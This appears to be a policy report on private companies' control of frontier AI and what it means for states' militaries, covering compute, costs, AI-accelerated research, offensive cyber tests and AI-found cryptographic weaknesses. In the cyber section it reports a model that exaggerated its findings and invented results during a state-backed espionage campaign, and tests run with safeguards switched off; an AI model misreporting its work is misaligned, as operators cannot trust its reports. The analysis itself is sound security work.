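# Private control of frontier AI and what it means for states and their armed forces

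## Frontier AI, the firms that make it and the states that use it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. A handful of private companies build it, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and governments and armed forces in many countries now use it. The companies raised most of the money to develop it themselves. The leading American ones keep their best systems on computers that they or their business partners run, and sell access over a network. A government that relies on such a system usually owns no part of it and has little legal authority over the company that does, unless that company is based in its country.

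### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or computer code and returns text one fragment, or token, at a time. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word. Numbers inside the function, called weights, determine which token comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, according to *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of models by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

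Training sets the weights. The developer starts from arbitrary values, has the model predict the next token in a vast body of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the developer has the model attempt problems in mathematics, programming and other fields, and reinforces whatever led to good answers. The result is a set of files that is easy to copy, even though it is the most expensive thing an AI firm makes. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

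Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. A firm trains a given model roughly once, but inference happens every time someone uses it. Both training and inference need processing power, or compute, most of which comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the American firm OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that the largest current models took more than ten billion times the compute of the largest in 2010. They put the number of GPUs dedicated to AI in the United States at more than five million.

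Inference, the running of a trained model, used to take little compute and attract little interest. That changed in autumn 2024, when developers found that a model could solve harder problems if it used more compute to reason before answering. Two states with identical model weights may now get different results because one has enough compute to run the model's reasoning for longer. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest tracking a country's "National Inference Compute", the rate at which it can produce model output of a given quality.

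A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses the term for the largest and most capable systems at the time of writing. Which models qualify changes quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale before the end of November. The term excludes narrow systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Such software may matter a great deal in a battle, but it does one job, and far more organisations can build it.

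### Using a closed model and holding an open one

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests over a network to machines owned by someone else, which run the model and return an answer. GPT-6 Astra is a typical example. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its size. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with eleven providers offering access. All eleven offer the same model on OpenAI's terms, so a customer in a dispute with one host can move to another, but has no other source for the model if the dispute is with OpenAI.

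The developer of a closed model also decides who gets which version, and its usage policy sets what customers may do with it. In September 2026, the American firm Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer can also update a model, retire it or change what the model refuses to do, and customers may learn of the change only from the model's answers.

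An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open-source, though the developer may well keep the training data and methods private. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and disconnect those machines from the internet. They can also train the model further on their own material, and nobody can recall their copy. Artificial Analysis lists 29 hosts for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, including Z.ai itself. The others can keep running the model without Z.ai's servers.

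A state that downloads a model has to find the chips, electricity and engineers to run it. It has only the version it downloaded, and the developer still decides whether to release a better one.

### From the chip to the soldier

Suppose an army analyst asks a model to summarise a week of drone reports. The analyst uses a program built by an integrator, which sends the request to a cloud provider's data centre. There, a developer's model processes it on a chip maker's processors. Supply can stop at any of these layers, but faster at some than at others.

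| Layer | What it supplies | Who can interrupt supply | When the user feels it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | Processors for training and inference | The maker, or a state that controls its exports | Over months or years, as demand grows and hardware ages |
| Cloud provider | Data centres that store and run the model | The provider, its home state, or the state where the building stands | At once |
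| Model developer | The weights, or access to them | For a closed model, the firm or its home state; for open weights already downloaded, nobody | At once for a closed model; for an open one, when no new version appears |
| Integrator | Software that joins the model to military data, maps and networks | The integrator or its home state | When support or licences end |
| User | Staff, orders and a working connection | The user's own government, or an enemy who jams or cuts the link | At once |

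A frontier model comes without access to an army's maps, files or classified networks. Integrators build the connections and control who sees what, a role that outsiders tend to overlook. In the United States, IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* finds that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate the total value of federal AI contracts, while 87 per cent of vendors hold only one or two. Most of this is defence business, since federal AI spending "remains intently focused on the Defense Department" (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026). Arms manufacturers do this work too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Anduril and Lockheed Martin among the firms that have partnered with AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. An army's contract may therefore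 be with a different company from the one that made the model.

The layers overlap. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs one of the largest clouds and trains its own frontier models. More important for a foreign buyer, the leading chip designers, cloud providers, model developers and integrators are mostly American, so a state that buys the best at every layer has several suppliers under US jurisdiction.

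A state that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre doesn't depend on a cloud provider or, for the version it holds, on the developer, but it still needs the processors. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that, across the market as a whole, more competition among models doesn't remove the dependence on advanced chips, very large clouds and capital.

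### The leading firms and models in December 2026

Three American firms lead in frontier AI: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with the Gemini 4 family. All three keep the weights of these models closed. Woodward and Rogoyski also count Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, among the frontier systems.

Which of the three is ahead depends on who is testing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. They judged Fable 5.2 clever and expensive. Their benchmark deliberately excludes government work, so it is an unreliable guide to how well the models would serve a defence ministry. A high rank is also only relative to other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2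 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own capability index.

The Chinese developers come next, and they publish the weights of many of their strongest models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in late November 2026, compared with 35 for Tencent's Hy4, 33 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 32 for GLM-5.3. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the same index, according to a Google slide that Willison describes. The gap is harder to express in time, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relays a Mozilla estimate of about four months. American and European firms also publish weights. Inkling 2 Small, from the American firm Thinking Machines, scored 31, and Mistral Large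 4, from France, scored 26.

### The firm, its home state and the dependent state

A frontier firm is a company able to train frontier models. Its home state is the state whose law governs it, in practice the United States or China. A dependent state uses frontier models but hosts no firm able to build them. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar distinction between "producer" states and the rest, which they say depend on the producers to varying degrees. France has its own developer, Mistral, though it is behind the leaders. Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it.

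A firm's home state can regulate it, license its exports and buy its products. But the leading laboratories understand what they are building better than the regulators do, as Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Segal thinks the balance is clearer in China, where the Communist Party is in command even though firms and the state do not always want the same thing.

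A dependent state deals with the firm mainly as a customer. It can regulate what the firm sells on its territory, and a large market such as the European Union has some influence there, but the model weights and the engineers are out of its reach. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, Fried argues that once AI becomes critical infrastructure, the ability to suspend access gives a provider strategic leverage. Segal can imagine firms using this leverage against weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

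A dependent state deals with the home state through diplomacy, and in many cases the two are allies. Such a state has a treaty with the home state and a contract with the firm, but neither agreement includes all three parties.

How much this matters depends on the country. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), which looks at the question from Africa, describes the controllable part of frontier AI as American and closed, and the open part as available to everyone, including attackers. Richer states have begun to hedge. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, reports that worry about dependence is pushing more countries to develop their own AI capabilities and "chokepoints", inputs that others need from them.

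### The contrast with nuclear weapons and satellite navigation

States have depended on other states' technology before, but in most of the famous cases a government paid for the technology and owned it. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, companies such as DuPont ran plants, but the US government financed the work and owned both the plants and the bombs. The US Department of Defense paid for the Global Positioning System, and the US Space Force operates the satellites. Russia, China and the European Union also used public money to build their own navigation systems. An ally that relied on American warheads or satellites could ask the government that owned them about them, and that government had usually signed the alliance treaty too.

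With AI, most of the money has come from the private sector. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with the more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. Segal also quotes the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues, who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds "the military research and development budgets of nearly every country".

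The claim is qualified with "nearly" because of the United States, whose defence department was to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. The claim looks safe for most other countries. Pruet and colleagues note that in 2016 American military research spending was $78.1 billion, more than seven times the combined total for all other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. The others therefore spent about $11 billion between them, and even a large rise since then would not bring them near the private AI total. China is not an OECD member, so this comparison does not cover it.

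The exact ratio is less reliable. Private investment pays for running commercial products as well as for research, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that public figures rarely separate the two. Their total also excludes much of what the big cloud companies spend on data centres, which they estimate at several times the private investment figure in 2025. The total is therefore too high in one respect and too low in another. OpenAI also has an interest in appearing as important as a defence ministry, though the underlying investment figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index.

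*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds that total commitments to AI infrastructure exceed the inflation-adjusted cost of either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. The commitments include $500 billion over four years for the Stargate data centres of OpenAI and its partners. Some of this money may never be spent.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces modern AI to decades of federally funded research, beginning with the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s. But that funding paid for ideas that anyone could use, and it gave no government a claim on the weights of Claude or Gemini. The US armed forces have to buy access to frontier models like any other customer, though on a much larger scale.

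## Why only a few firms can build the strongest models

### Shares of compute and of the top models

About 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, and companies from those two countries have built virtually all of the top-ranked models. Both claims come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It presents CNAS's index of government-backed AI projects, which launched in April 2026 and counted 185 projects by June, but the two claims rest on other data. The index excludes the United States and China under the rules in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). The compute share comes from a June 2025 Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters, and the claim about models comes from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The compute figure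 is therefore well over a year old, and it shows where the machines are located, regardless of who owns them.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that compute comes from chips Google designed. The other four companies depend mainly on Nvidia. These estimates come from a dataset that misses some owners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact share.

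OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list of owners because they rent most of their computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic therefore rents from Google, one of its main competitors. Both companies still have access to very large amounts of computing power. Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor that the industry used widely in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than one million.

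CNAS lists A.X K1, a South Korean model, among the government-backed projects. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on at most 1,536 chips of the H100's generation. OpenAI's fleet is roughly a thousand times larger. OpenAI uses some of those chips to serve customers rather than to train models, but even a tenth of the fleet would be more than a hundred times the number the consortium used.

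Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Google, for instance, rents much of its compute to other firms or uses it for other products, so Google DeepMind cannot use that part. The world has enough chips for more frontier firms than now exist, but a newcomer would have to get hundreds of thousands of them at once from a handful of owners, some of which sell rival models.

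### What it costs to compete

A model's errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, but each improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Better methods offset some of this increase, but the leading firms have used the savings to train more ambitious models, and their spending has kept rising.

The cost of staying at the frontier grows 2- to 3.5-fold each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely on *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). Costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Over five years, the slower of these two rates would raise costs about 80-fold and the faster more than 500-fold. Frontier firms face rising costs even though any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper to match, because the frontier keeps advancing.

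Much of the money goes to hardware. An H100 chip has sold for around $30,000 and draws up to 700 watts. The chips for a cluster of 100,000 would therefore cost about $3 billion, before servers, networking and a building. At full power they would draw 70 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment would bring the total to roughly 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Few sites have that much spare power, and a new grid connection can take years. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to seventeen such clusters, though it would use less than seventeen times the electricity because newer chips do more work per watt.

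A firm has to pay most of the cost of building a model before it can sell it, so it needs patient investors, who are mostly American. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 that private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. That is more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. The Next Web (2026), citing the same index, puts American private AI investment at 23 times China's, which would make China's about $12 billion.

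The comparison understates spending in both countries. In China, the state supplies more of the money, which a count of private investment leaves out. In the United States, the count leaves out much of the capital spending of the largest technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025, nearly one and a half times the private total, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Those companies pay for data centres with profits from search, shopping and office software. Start-ups have no such business to draw on, and few governments have budgeted on that scale.

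Once a firm is at the frontier, revenue from its customers helps keep it there by paying for the compute to train better models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. The 2026 rate is the least reliable of the three figures because it projects a few months of growth over a full year.

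### People who have done it before

Chips and money are not enough to build the strongest models. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are among the five biggest owners of AI compute, but none of them makes one of the three leading model families. Anthropic and OpenAI each make one, although they own little compute.

Few firms can build the strongest models partly because experienced staff are expensive and hard to find. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses in developing models such as GPT-4, each costing tens of millions of dollars. CNAS also lists talent, along with compute, data and capital, among the things that only a handful of countries have enough of to build a competitive frontier model. Universities can teach how a model works, but people learn to keep a training run going across 100,000 chips by doing it, and few employers have that many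 chips. Experienced people therefore tend to move among the same companies. This advantage could erode, however, because the AI Index reports that the United States has become less able to attract AI talent from abroad.

Know-how also stays inside a firm because the firm guards it. When outside evaluators examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was taking out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

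### AI that speeds up AI research

Those evaluators came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and were trying to find out whether Anthropic's own models were helping the company build better ones. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

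METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale.

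| Way of estimating | Rate of improvement, with the earlier period as 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; figures near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain the change, although it thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and messier work may have improved less.

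With most of the best evidence redacted, outsiders can check only part of the case. One thing in its favour is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.)

Anthropic's safety policy sets special conditions that apply once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its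 overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Google had reached a different conclusion about its own laboratory a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

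The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Suppose that writing code takes up a third of a research project and AI makes the coding five times faster. The project still takes 73 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of less than 1.4 times. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.5 times, because choosing experiments, waiting for chips to run them and interpreting the results would take as long as before. Google could therefore hand most of its coding to AI and see little change in its overall pace of research. AI could double the pace of research at Anthropic only if it also shortened much of the other work.

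Google's account has since shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a measured finding in a safety report, but he made it after several more Gemini 4 releases, and conditions may have changed by then.

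Newcomers are at a disadvantage on either account. If METR is right about Anthropic, a firm with a strong model builds the next one sooner. If Google's October finding is the better guide, compute and money decide who leads, and the same few firms have the most of both. A smaller developer can buy access to a leading model for its own research, but it cannot buy access to a model the leader has not released.

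### Models that stay inside the firm

Public rankings compare only models that outsiders can test. A developer may use a stronger model internally for weeks or months before release while it checks for safety problems, trains a cheaper version or keeps the advantage to itself. METR's work gives a rare view of how much this matters. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

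A firm's lead can be larger than it appears if the firm uses its new models privately for longer than its rivals do before releasing them. Suppose one firm waits five months to release each model and a rival waits one. If the rival's public models appear to be three months behind, it is really seven months behind, because the leader waited four months longer to release its own. If both firms wait equally long, the gap between their public models matches the real one. Nobody outside the firms knows the actual delays, and they probably vary from model to model.

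Benchmarks can mislead even about released models. METR gives two possible explanations for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, so benchmark rankings would understate its position.

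A company's own hints about what it has not released deserve some suspicion, since they impress investors and customers. Woodward and Rogoyski accuse the developers of mixing marginal improvements with announcements about how dangerous their models are, partly to fund enormous training costs. METR's evidence is better because its staff saw internal data, but it covers only one firm and cannot show how far ahead of the others that firm is.

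### How secure the leaders are

No firm stays in front for long. By late September 2026, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its lighter Flash class. Its next such model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model above Flash (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's recovery was smaller than that 23-point gain, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 41. It still surprised FutureSearch, which makes AI-related forecasts and had described Google as far behind the frontier. Argon became generally available on 13 October, five months before a date that FutureSearch had given only a one-in-ten chance of beating.

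A leaked Google memo from 2023 said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski take this to mean that nothing fundamental prevents one laboratory from overtaking another. Argon supports their view, but the company that caught up was the largest owner of AI compute in the world. The leader can change often even if only the same few companies are able to compete.

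China is the better counterexample. In May 2023, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to The Next Web's account of the AI Index. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and the two countries have since traded the lead several times. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on LMArena with 1,503 points, and a model from the Chinese firm ByteDance had 1,464.

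MeriTalk gives that lead as 2.7 per cent, which is 39 points as a share of ByteDance's score, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. The ranking uses the same kind of scale as chess ratings, on which a player *d* points ahead can expect to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of games. A 39-point lead therefore means that a person comparing answers from the two models would have preferred the American one about 56 per cent of the time, which is a small advantage for 23 times the private investment.

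Votes on everyday questions, however, may understate how much models differ on harder work. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent software flaws to exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, being able to run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the full difference. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, the best Chinese model was still 15 points behind Gemini 4 Neon in late November. Chinese firms have come close enough to show that American levels of private investment are not strictly necessary. They have added to the number of firms near the frontier, but all of those firms are still in America or China.

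The leaders' finances are harder to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most commercial frontier laboratories carry a ratio of debt to income that few other industries would tolerate. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to keep paying rent on most of their compute, and their growing training budgets depend on revenue or new investment growing too. Todd's cycle of revenue and compute can also run backwards. If a firm's sales stall, it can afford fewer chips, its next model is weaker, and customers have less reason to stay. Google is safer in this respect because it owns its chips and its parent company has other profits.

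A financial crisis would not necessarily allow more firms to compete, because five American companies would still own most of the chips. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, one of those companies would most likely buy its models and hire its engineers, leaving fewer independent suppliers. A government that had built its systems around the failed firm's model would then have to deal with a new owner, on terms it had no part in negotiating.

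## What a lead in AI is worth to a military

A better model helps an armed force only if it can do something a rival's model can't, or do it sooner, and the force can act on the result. The best evidence of when that happens comes from cyber operations, because governments can test models on simulated networks and publish the scores. Far less evidence is public about intelligence analysis and targeting.

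### Breaking into networks

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published results from a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models did worst where they had little training data and where they had to manage several processes at once.

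Newer models soon overtook those results. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. In later AISI tests, an updated Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

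AISI has since built harder networks to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in every run they completed, with no human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. A state limited to the older model would have had no working tool for this attack, a difference that an average score across many benchmarks can obscure.

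These figures come from a simulation in which AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers get less cyber capability. When OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release Astra, it said the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The value of a lead to an army therefore depends partly on which version of the model the firm will sell it.

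Real operations have been less impressive than the simulations. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

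Those numbers come from Anthropic, which could study the campaign because the attackers were using its product. A state that attacks with a closed model gives the developer a chance to monitor the attack and cut off the state's access. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

An attacker who knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found can get into systems whose owners have installed every update. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found critical flaws on its own in every major operating system and web browser. Signals agencies have long kept some such flaws secret to use for spying. When a company reports a flaw and the software maker fixes it, every agency that was using the flaw loses it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches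 at record rates in the summer of 2026. A laboratory's lead can thus strengthen defenders everywhere, including in hostile states, if they install the updates.

No comparable rise in attacks had followed by late September, but on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since that month, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and the agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A week later it responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

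### Finding weaknesses in cryptography

Armed forces use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. Two common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. With RSA, the problem is to find the two large prime numbers multiplied together to make a public key. A large quantum computer could solve it, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" methods that rely on different mathematics.

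HAWK was a candidate for this new generation. It is a digital signature scheme, used to prove that a message is genuine, and its international design team included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two years of expert review as a possible American standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

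A key with a strength of *n* bits takes about 2^*n* steps to break, so halving its strength cuts the work to about 2^(*n*/2) steps. For *n* = 128, that is a drop from about 3.4 × 10^38 steps to about 1.8 × 10^19, which a well-funded attacker could consider attempting. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No army had to change anything, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling.

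The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better, because the world was already choosing new cryptographic methods and AI could help test them before people adopted them.

A joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on 5 December described the findings that alarmed Washington. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two firms had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The firms had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, whose details remain secret, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of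 discovery.

The statement did not name the weak algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Nobody has publicly broken an RSA key of the usual length, at least 2,048 bits. The number that Claude helped to factor in September had 896 bits.

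The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. On 2 December it told operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It and two other agencies also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the advice to papers Anthropic had published two days earlier, which somewhat weakened the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards.

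The secret finding was separate from Anthropic's research. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new and valid and affected algorithms currently in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). American companies had made the discovery, which bore on Britain's secrets, but Whitehouse said the NCSC learned of it through classified channels from its US government partner. Whether Washington told its other allies is not public.

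*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The request was already weeks old, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three firms, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China might steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

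The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The firms do not mention a pause in their statement, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The firms, the NSA and the NCSC all confirm the discoveries, but the evidence for the request to pause comes from unnamed sources. Two news organisations reported the request, and neither described a legal order. If their accounts are right, the US government learned of a major advance in codebreaking from private companies and then had to ask them to stop working on it.

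A secret weakness in an enemy's codes is most useful before the enemy changes them, so a public warning gives up some of the advantage. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. But new codes can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted material to read later. A codebreaking lead of a few months could therefore expose years of old traffic.

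### Why companies now make such discoveries

Signals agencies used to be far ahead in cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997. IBM's researchers knew of a powerful codebreaking technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but the company kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA, and academics didn't publish it until around 1990. The agencies could hire many of the best mathematicians, show them results that outsiders never saw and buy computers that few others could afford.

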